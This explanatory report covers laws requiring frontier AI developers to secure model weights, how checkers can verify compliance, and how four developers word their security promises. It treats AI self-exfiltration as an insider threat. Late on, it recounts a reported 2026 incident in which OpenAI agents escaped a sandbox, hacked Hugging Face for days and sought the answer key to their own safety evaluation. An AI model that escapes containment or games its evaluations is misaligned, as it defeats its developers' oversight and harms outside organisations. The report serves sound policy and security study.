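# Legal Duties to Protect AI Model Weights: How Compliance Is Checked and How Developers Responded

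## What model weights are and which laws require them to be protected

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a very large number of weights and a comparatively small amount of code that applies them to what the user types. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 Illinois law, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so protecting a model requires protecting its weights.

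Developers of the most capable models have legal duties to protect their weights against theft, or at least to publish how they protect them. The European Union's rules were the first to take effect, on 2 August 2025, followed by California's on 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's provisions on weights take effect a year later.

### Why a stolen copy is gone for good

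A leading model is expensive to train but cheap to run. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a finished model, someone who has its weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

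While the weights stay on the developer's servers, outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. The developer can log their requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines, and the holder of that copy can duplicate it at will. Developers also build many of a model's safeguards into its weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version.

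RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, "arguably two", citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two counts presumably differ because the report mentions theft and leakage as separate routes. The lack of documented thefts is weak evidence that governments have not stolen weights, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

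### Who might take them

RAND listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights, in nine groups, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Some need little skill or money. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and the software's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier.

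Criminal groups and industrial spies have a commercial motive to steal weights. Employees may have a motive too, and some already have the access an outsider would need to gain. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, but some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. States are the hardest attackers to stop because they can stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about, tamper with equipment before it reaches the buyer, or get their own people hired.

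A newer concern is that a model could copy its own weights to a machine outside the developer's control. In July 2026, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. A system that can do this has at least some of the skills it would need to copy out its own weights.

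### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report also introduced the usual scale for weight security, which grades a defense by the attackers it can probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

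Each level has a benchmark list of measures, which includes those from the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The experts agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their views differed widely on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND said the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

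Engineers still use the scale. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to move from SL3 toward SL4 by lengthening a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is named after RAND's top level. None of the four laws specifies a security level that a developer must reach.

### The four laws

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Roughly, these are models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists that threshold as under review. The duty applies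 regardless of the provider's revenue. The explanatory text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft among the dangers to consider, and mentions securing the weights as one means of protection.

A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter covers the protection of weights (the Code calls them "model parameters"). The Code is voluntary, but under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), models released from 2 August 2025 onward had to comply at once, but the Commission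 could not begin enforcement until 2 August 2026.

The amended text of *Article 113* of the EU AI Act keeps 2 August 2025 as the starting date for Chapter V, which contains Article 55. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, deferred other parts of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems.

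The American laws share a template, California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53). The act requires a "large frontier developer" to write, implement and publish a framework on how it manages catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other topics, the developer's cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

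New York's governor signed the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* summarizes the duty to protect weights in nearly the same words as California's law. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and its clause on weights follows the same wording.

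A developer is "large" if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and if, together with its affiliates, it had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the operations total. In Illinois, a developer that meets the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must publish a basic transparency report about the model, but does not have to publish anything about how it protects the weights.

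| Law | Who must comply | Duty on weights | Authority | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the Code is a voluntary way to comply) | Providers of models with systemic risk; the Act presumes this above 10^25 operations | Ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission, through the AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
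| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers: over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework that covers how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Same duty as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
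| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Same duty as California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Act: 1 January 2027; framework: 1 January 2028 |

Few companies meet these tests today. The drafters of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that the EU duty would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For the state laws, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models above 10^26 operations and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The firm reads the state laws as covering developers based outside the three states if users there can access their models.

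The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for a framework and an annual outside audit begin on 1 January 2028. The Act sets no separate date for transparency reports or incident reports, so those duties begin in 2027. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must also have a disclosure statement on file with the state, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contact people, and need not mention weights. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to a published account of its weight security during 2027 will therefore have to rely on California's or New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead lists transparency reports and safety incident reporting under 1 January 2028, together with the framework. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor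 signed the Act, also puts transparency reporting in 2028.

### A duty to protect and a duty to disclose

The EU requires adequate protection, while the state laws require a developer to describe its protection publicly and follow that description. If a company published and followed a framework whose defenses would stop only amateur hackers, the Commission could find the protection inadequate. A state attorney general would have a much harder case, because the state laws set no minimum strength for the defenses.

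The state laws still require developers to do more than publish a framework. The California Legislature described SB 53 as requiring developers to "comply with" their frameworks, and Illinois can fine a developer that breaks its own. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which makes a very weak plan awkward to publish. But Illinois lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, and the section on weight security is a likely place for redactions, so outside readers may find little there to check.

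By contrast, the European duty sets a substantive standard but leaves it open to interpretation. Under Recital 115, protection should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", and competent security engineers could disagree about what that means for a given model. The Code reduces this uncertainty for its signatories by listing specific measures.

The duties also differ in scope. The state laws cover only "unreleased" weights, a term that the Illinois Act does not define. The term most naturally means weights that the developer has not made available for public download. On that reading, the laws would cover a model that millions of people use through an app, since those users never receive the weights. They would not cover open-weight models, and RAND likewise saw no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download.

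It is also unclear whether the phrase "internal or external parties" in the Illinois clause on weights includes the model itself. A separate item in the same list requires the developer to describe how it manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, so a model's escape attempt may fall under that item instead.

Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but unauthorized access to model weights, or their removal, counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft alone therefore creates no duty under this provision to tell the state, even if a foreign intelligence service takes a developer's most capable model.

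## Turning a legal duty into points that can be checked

A checker can't directly observe whether a company's security is "adequate", so they have to break the duty down into statements that evidence could prove false, such as "the company's register lists every device that holds a copy of the weights". The EU Code contains many such statements, but the American state laws contain almost none, so a checker applying those laws has to draw them from the developer's own framework.

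The relevant part of the Code is Commitment 6, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. A checker should first determine whether the model is exempt, since an exemption ends the inquiry under the Code. If it is not exempt, the checker should then identify which attackers the developer has committed to stopping, which of the listed measures it has in place, and any substitutes it uses instead.

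### The exemption for less capable models

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free.

A developer that relies on the exemption should be able to name the downloadable model it is comparing against and produce test results for both models. Commitment 6 does not specify which tests count, or what happens when one model is better at biology and worse at programming. The Code is more specific about when a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The developer must show that the new model scores essentially no higher on tests of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk in question. A checker could reasonably ask for the same evidence for the exemption. Under the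 Code, readers should also interpret its terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. On that reading, a model that is better than every downloadable model at helping to make biological weapons should not be exempt because its general scores are mediocre.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) specifies in its glossary that "model" means a single version when a developer's model is compared with the best downloadable model. A developer may hold several versions of a model, including some with few or no safeguards. If the version it sells falls behind the best downloadable model but a stronger internal version stays ahead, the developer must still protect the stronger one.

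The answer can also change from month to month as new downloadable models appear, so any claim to the exemption needs a date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organization that evaluates AI models, applies the duty to any model that matches or exceeds all open-weight models, so a tie does not qualify for the exemption. For a model outside the exemption, the duty lasts until the developer releases the weights for download or securely deletes them. This includes retired models, so a checker should ask for deletion records for any that have dropped off the developer's list.

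Even a valid exemption does not prove compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and Article 55 itself contains no exemption for less capable models.

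### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires the developer to write a Security Goal that names the attackers its defenses should stop. These must include "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and any other attackers the developer expects. The Goal must also take account of the model's current and expected capabilities.

The glossary defines the first two groups. The outside attackers are roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. They are similar to the cybercrime syndicates that RAND's SL3 should stop. The insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who got hired, and AI models that copy out their own weights. The definition also covers accidental leaks.

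These definitions give several pass-or-fail checks. A Goal falls short of the minimum if it covers only outside hackers, treats executives as trustworthy by definition, or covers human insiders but not AI models.

States are a harder case because the Code does not name them. A Security Goal covers them only if the developer counts them among "other expected threat actors". In a 2025 report that predates the Code, Anthropic described its security measures under ASL-3, a tier in its own safety policy, as protection against non-state attackers. That description is clear enough to test, but it excludes foreign intelligence agencies. A signatory that excludes them from its Security Goal should have to explain why it does not expect them to attack. That explanation becomes less convincing as models become more useful for espionage and war.

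METR uses SL3 as the example target in its template and notes that, as of August 2025, well-developed measures for SL4 and above did not yet exist. A developer with a more ambitious Goal, such as stopping leading state agencies, would have had no finished set of measures to adopt, so the checker would have had to judge an unfinished program of work.

### From listed measures to evidence

Measure 6.2 requires the developer to implement the measures in Appendix 4, each of which serves a stated security objective. Appendices 4.1 to 4.4 contain 18 objectives: four on general security, six on protecting the weights themselves, four on the software and people that can access them, and four on insider threats. Appendix 4.5 adds outside security reviews and other tests of these defenses.

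Some of the measures are easier to check than others. Some include a figure, such as a review of access at least every six months. Others don't. For example, the developer must limit the number of people with direct access, but the Code sets no maximum, and RAND's experts disagreed about what it should be. A third group applies only "as appropriate", including confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield the weights while the model is running.

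The Code rarely specifies what would prove that a measure is in place, so the evidence and warning signs below are inferences from its wording.

| Measure | Evidence that would show it | Sign that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Secure register of all devices and locations that store weights | An independent search of the company's storage finds no copy that the register omits; entries include backups, partly trained versions and copies at cloud providers | The register lists only the copies that serve customers, or all its entries date from the week before the check |
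| Encryption in transport and storage, with at least 256-bit security and keys on a Trusted Platform Module (a chip that guards keys) | Settings for every location in the register; a test in which someone copies a file without the key and cannot load it | The policy names a strong cipher, but the key sits in a file on the same server as the weights |
| Access only for authorized people and software, with a check at least every six months | Two consecutive dated reviews, the names each one removed, and system logs showing that those accounts stopped working | No review has ever removed anyone; former employees' accounts still work; the list covers people but not software |
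| Limit on the number of people with direct access, through interfaces that lack extra protections | A count taken from the live permission system, with a reason for each person, repeated over time | The official list is short, but dozens of administrators can add themselves to it |
| Background checks on employees and contractors who have access or might reasonably obtain it | Completion dates that precede each person's first access, matched against the permission system | Checks cover employees but not contractors, or omit the staff who run the permission system |

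The register is the best place to start, because the other checks depend on it. If a researcher copies a half-trained model to a spare server and tells nobody, no one will check whether that server encrypts its disks or who can log in to it. Confirming that the register's existing entries are accurate would not reveal the unlisted copy, so the checker has to search the storage systems first and then compare the results with the register.

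The encryption measure requires 256-bit *security*, which is not always the same as a 256-bit *key*. The ciphers that usually protect stored files generally provide as many bits of security as their keys have. The elliptic-curve keys that commonly set up encrypted connections provide only about half as many, so a 256-bit key gives roughly 128 bits of security. Taken literally, the measure would rule out many ordinary encrypted connections for moving weights, unless the developer also encrypts the files before sending them. It is also unclear whether the measure's phrase "as appropriate" applies only to encrypting stored weights or also to encrypting weights in transport. A checker should ask the developer which reading it adopted and see whether its systems match.

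The Code extends background checks to people who might reasonably obtain access and to those who manage the systems that control it. A company that checks only the people on its access list could miss the engineer who maintains the list, who may be a more attractive target for a foreign recruiter than most of the researchers on it.

### When the developer uses a substitute

A developer may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, for instance because its infrastructure works differently. It must justify the change in its Model Report, so a written argument should exist before any checker asks for one.

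A developer might keep its encryption keys in a cloud provider's hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, instead of on the chip the Code lists. The objective is to prevent unauthorized access to weights in transport and storage, so the checker would ask who can instruct the device to decrypt them. The substitute passes if only authorized parties can do so and no attacker named in the Security Goal could gain that ability.

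Another developer might replace the register with an annual email asking team leaders where they keep their weights. Even if everyone answered promptly, this would not meet the objective of accountability over all copies, because it would miss any copy that a team leader forgot or that someone made after the last reply.

The Code gives substitute measures the same standing as the measures they replace. Samwald and colleagues write that an alternative that works at least as well and more efficiently should be recognized as an advance in the state of the art. This leaves room for better engineering, but it also means that a missing measure never proves a breach on its own, so the checker has to find out what the developer did instead.

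### What the state laws fix

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of ten topics. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes and transfers, whether by insiders or outsiders. From this wording a checker can establish whether:

- the developer has published a framework;
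- the framework discusses cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights;
- the discussion covers both modification and transfer;
- it covers both insiders and outsiders.

A developer could arguably satisfy all of this with one sentence that names no attacker, measure or number: "We use industry-standard controls to prevent employees and outsiders from altering or removing unreleased weights without permission." The Illinois General Assembly used the same verb, "approaches". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is somewhat stricter, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. One vague sentence would probably not be detailed enough, but the act does not specify how much detail is required.

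Compliance is easier to check when a developer's framework makes specific promises, because all three laws require the developer to follow its own framework. If the framework promises two-party authorization for access to weights, a measure Anthropic lists in its ASL-3 report, the checker can pick twenty instances of access from the logs and look for two approvals on each. If it promises egress bandwidth controls, which restrict how much data can leave a network, the checker can try to send out a large dummy file and see whether the system stops it. The checker can't test a promise to "take security seriously" in this way, because it doesn't name a specific measure.

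The legal standard therefore differs from company to company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found weight security in 11 of the developer policies it compared, and noted that some of the policies differ substantially from others. The arrangement also rewards companies for making few, vague promises, because it is harder to show that they have broken them. Reputation and pressure from customers may encourage companies to be more specific. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic set out its plan on 19 December 2025, nearly two weeks before the law took effect and ahead of every other major developer.

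A developer can also change the standard it has set. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, but none of the three laws requires the new version to be as strong as the old one. A checker needs the version that was in force on the date in question, and should compare successive versions to see whether the developer has removed any promises.

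Copying the Code's language into a state framework would not necessarily help. METR's template lists the objectives of Appendix 4, such as tracking all copies of the weights, and leaves a blank for the Security Goal and the specific measures. A developer that published the list without filling in the blank would state its objectives without committing to any specific measures.

### How much the developer decides

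The Code is firmer than the state laws, but it also leaves much to the developer's discretion. The developer chooses its own Security Goal, subject to the minimum in the glossary, and a lower Goal is easier to meet. Commitment 6 also requires security good enough to keep the systemic risks from theft and unauthorized access "acceptable". The developer writes the criteria for what is acceptable, though it must justify them and include a safety margin. A regulator that thinks a Goal is too low would have to challenge that justification, which is harder than showing that a measure is missing.

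The word "appropriate" causes a similar problem. Samwald and colleagues define it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practices, the state of the art, or methods beyond that. The definition permits any of these, although the Code treats them as different levels. Best practice is what providers of such models accept as best, and the state of the art goes further. An introductory clause says that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art. A checker can use this clause to argue for more than best practice, but it does not settle what a particular case requires.

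Developers may sensibly phase measures in as a model's capabilities grow, since a small early version may not be worth stealing. But unless the developer fixed the trigger for a measure beforehand, a checker who finds it missing cannot tell a breach from a plan to add it later. The Code helps somewhat by requiring the developer's framework to describe, in general terms, which security measures each level of risk will require. METR's template gives a more precise trigger. At one of its levels, the developer must have SL3 protection before developing a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A checker can then compare the date the protection was in place with the date of the model's development. A trigger tied to public release would be much weaker, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist.

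Developers make the serious objection that fixed rules become outdated. Anthropic has argued for minimum transparency standards that stay flexible and lightweight, so that they can adapt as consensus on best practices emerges. A rule written in 2025 could require engineers to maintain a defense that attackers have since learned to bypass, taking time from work on a better one. The Code's chairs shared this concern. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

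In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also worries about rules going out of date, and it faults the California law for lacking a way to update itself. But it concludes that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and hold companies to them. That answers much of the objection, provided the agency has the staff to keep its standards current. The objection is also stronger for some measures than for others. Particular encryption methods may become obsolete, but developers will probably always need to know where their copies of the weights are.

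The other part of the reply is that attackers can learn from detailed rules what to expect. This is true of certain settings, such as how much data can leave a network before an alarm sounds. A thief who knows that limit can take the weights in smaller pieces. It is much less true of a background check or a strong cipher, which should work even if the attacker knows about it. The argument is also stronger against publishing sensitive details than against requiring them, because a regulator could set an exact limit, or examine one the developer chose, without making the figure public.

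## What a developer's own statements prove

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's weight security comes from the developer itself. The EU and California both start with self-attestation, in which the company describes its own security and no outsider has to confirm the description first. The description is still evidence, because the company takes a legal risk if it lies. How much it proves depends mostly on its wording, and some current wording proves very little.

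### What California makes developers publish

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the central provision of SB 53, which requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A review that changes nothing satisfies this rule, and the developer doesn't have to publish the review. Because the developer has 30 days to publish a material change, the public version can be up to a month out of date. For example, a developer could drop two-person approval for access to weights on 1 March and leave the old promise on its website for most of the month. A checker should ask when a change took effect as well as when the company published it.

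The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. The report doesn't have to cover weight security, though a developer could mention it among the "other steps" it took to follow its framework. A large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't read these summaries because amendments to the bill made them confidential, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

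Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. If someone steals a model in 2028, an investigator could ask for a passage that the developer redacted in 2026. But the requirement preserves only details that the developer wrote down and then removed, so a developer that writes only "we encrypt our weights" has no fuller version to keep.

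SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about following their own frameworks. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes the company's incident response as "27/7/365", an impossible figure that would mislead nobody.

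Legislators added an exception for developers' statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A security chief who says that the company encrypts every copy of its weights, and sincerely believes it, may still be acting unreasonably if he or she has never asked anyone to check. Companies therefore have a reason to keep evidence for each statement they publish, and an investigator should ask for that evidence first.

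Of the three laws, only California's has required developers to publish anything, because New York's and Illinois's are not yet in effect.

### What the AI Office receives

In Europe, the fullest statement goes to the regulator. A signatory of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must give the AI Office a Model Report for each model it puts on the market, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must set out in the report its Security Goal and all the security measures in place. It must also explain how the measures meet the Goal and how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's report.

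The explanation is the most useful part for a checker, who can find flaws in it without inspecting a data center. If the Goal includes insiders but every listed measure targets outside hackers, the AI Office can see the gap from the document. California has no equivalent, since a developer there can list its practices without arguing that they are sufficient against any particular kind of attacker.

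The European public gets much less. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary of a Model Report must describe the security measures at a high level. A journalist or customer will probably learn about as much from a European summary as from a Californian framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code.

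### Why lying is risky

In California, a misleading disclosure can bring civil liability, according to the law firm ZwillGen. In the EU, the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A Model Report may not count as such a reply, so an official who doubts a statement in one would do well to ask the provider about it in a formal request for information.

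A developer can be held liable only if somebody discovers the violation, and employees are the most likely to do so. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted on an online forum, explains that whistleblowers may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain other employees. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The second ground makes bad weight security much easier to report, because an engineer who finds an unencrypted copy of weights that the developer publicly promised to encrypt doesn't have to argue that it poses a catastrophic risk.

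However, journalists are not on the list of people to whom employees may disclose, and according to the Assembly's analysis, amendments removed contractors from the protection. Contractors often guard buildings, maintain servers and test networks, so they may see problems that a company's own researchers miss. In the EU, the AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors, to people who report violations of the Act.

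Readers can also compare developers' statements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that when one provider publishes a detailed commitment, it is evidence against rivals' claims that such commitments are impractical. Comparing versions requires some care with dates. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, lists four dated versions of its framework, so a reader can tell which was in force on a given day. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve company policies covers Google DeepMind's third version and Meta's original framework, but both companies replaced those versions in April 2026.

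### How four developers describe their weight security

Four large developers have published passages that a checker can compare. OpenAI (2026) released its framework on 28 May, and xAI (2026), Elon Musk's AI company, put the current version of its framework into effect on 30 June. The other two passages come from general safety frameworks: version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta introduced version 2 on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

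The test in the table is whether someone with full access to the company could observe something that contradicts the sentence.

| Developer | A claim that could be proved false | What would disprove it | A claim that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Encryption protects weights "at rest and in transit" | One unencrypted copy on a company server | Controls "adapt to changing risks and operational needs" |
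| xAI | xAI will keep a documented Security Goal and review it at least every year | No such document, or no review for over a year | xAI has "appropriate information security standards" |
| Google DeepMind | Google's security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing (simulated attacks) | No record of any test | Security has reached the recommended level, or Google otherwise judges it adequate |
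| Meta | Reports on new models will include an overview of weight security | A published report without one | Weight security meets "a baseline of controls", which Meta does not list |

OpenAI lists the most measures, but some of its promises are weaker than they look. It writes that access controls protect the weights and gives multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging as examples. Because these are only examples, a log entry showing that one person opened the weights alone would not clearly contradict the statement. Elsewhere, OpenAI writes that it "may" monitor and log how it grants access to the weights, which is true whatever it does. Its claim to screen employees and contractors is much stronger, since a single unscreened contractor would disprove it. In this passage, OpenAI names insiders as a threat but does not specify which outside attackers its defenses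 should stop.

xAI does name them. Its Security Goal is to cover sophisticated non-state attackers, insiders and state-sponsored attackers. That is an ambitious list to set beside the measures xAI mentions, which are encryption, access based on a person's role, and real-time monitoring. RAND's benchmark for stopping most state operations calls for four independent layers of security, among many other things. xAI may have more than it lists, but its text only commits it to *identifying* the attackers its measures are designed to stop. A theft by a foreign intelligence agency would not prove the sentence false.

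An earlier framework from xAI (2025) said "This FAIF complies with" California's law, where FAIF is xAI's abbreviation for the framework. This is a legal opinion about the document, which a checker can test by comparing the document with the statute. It is not evidence of what happens on xAI's servers.

The easiest claims to confirm are those backed by a certificate. OpenAI and xAI both cite SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside accounting firm examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI also cites certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A checker can ask for the report and read its scope. These examinations cover only the systems the company put forward, so a clean report on the servers behind a chatbot would not show whether a research cluster holding next year's model is secure.

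*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's new version, reports that Google has raised its recommended security level for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. A security engineer could test a company against that standard. But Google also allows itself to proceed if it judges its security adequate for other reasons, for instance because similar models have the same protection. If all the leading developers had weak security, each could call its own adequate because it matched the others'.

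Google justifies this by arguing that its measures reduce the risk to society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. A thief who can't get into Google could indeed steal an equally capable model from a less careful rival. That may be a sensible way for Google to decide how much to spend, but it leaves the recommended level as a target that Google can miss without breaking its framework.

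Meta's wording gets weaker as the danger rises. For a model that reaches its "high" risk threshold, Meta will start protocols for "heightened access controls" and security protections against theft. For one that reaches the more severe "critical" threshold, it will do so "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". A checker could hardly prove that Meta had left out a practicable measure, since Meta knows its own costs best. Meta's baseline controls apply to models it releases under its framework, which can include models whose weights stay private. For a model still in training, Meta says strong security is "important" if the model may enable a catastrophe, but it is unclear what more it promises.

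The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that company frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. The passages on weights from OpenAI and xAI support this conclusion, since neither states how many people can access the weights or how quickly the company would notice a theft.

Some companies also publish more than one policy, so a checker has to cite the right one. Anthropic wrote that its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the protection of weights, is its document for SB 53, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI similarly separates its Frontier Governance Framework from its older Preparedness Framework. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may fall outside SB 53's duty to follow the framework. The ban on false statements could still apply, since it covers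 anything a developer states about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### What a true statement leaves open

A control can fail even when the company has described it accurately. OpenAI's framework includes the sentence "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means that models run in a sealed environment with limited ability to send data out. Less than two months later, in the breakout of July 2026, OpenAI's systems hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the intrusion lasted several days, that the agent carried out more than 17,000 actions, and that it was trying to steal the answer key to its own safety evaluation.

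OpenAI's sentence about sandboxes may have been true even though the agent got out, since OpenAI could have had a sandbox that restricted egress by default. OpenAI also writes that it continuously monitors its environments, yet the letter cites a Reuters report whose sources said that OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for a week. Monitoring software can run continuously while nobody acts on its alerts. The agent was trying to get an answer key, not its own weights, but egress restrictions are also one of the main obstacles to a model copying its weights elsewhere. The letter is not a finding that OpenAI broke SB 53.

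Omissions are even harder to detect. Neither OpenAI nor xAI mentions a register of every copy of the weights, the measure on which most other checks depend. Either company may have one and have left it out of a short public text (OpenAI calls its list of measures "non-exhaustive"), so a reader can't tell whether a register exists. The ban on misleading statements could cover a half-truth, such as boasting about background checks that skip most of the staff, but it probably doesn't cover silence. At best, an outside checker can list the Code's security objectives that the developer doesn't mention and ask about each.

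Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". This slightly overstates the law's weakness, because it also requires developers to do what they have written. The practical difficulty, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out, is that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The obvious alternative is an outside audit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as verification of a developer's claims through deep, secure access to non-public information.

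### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

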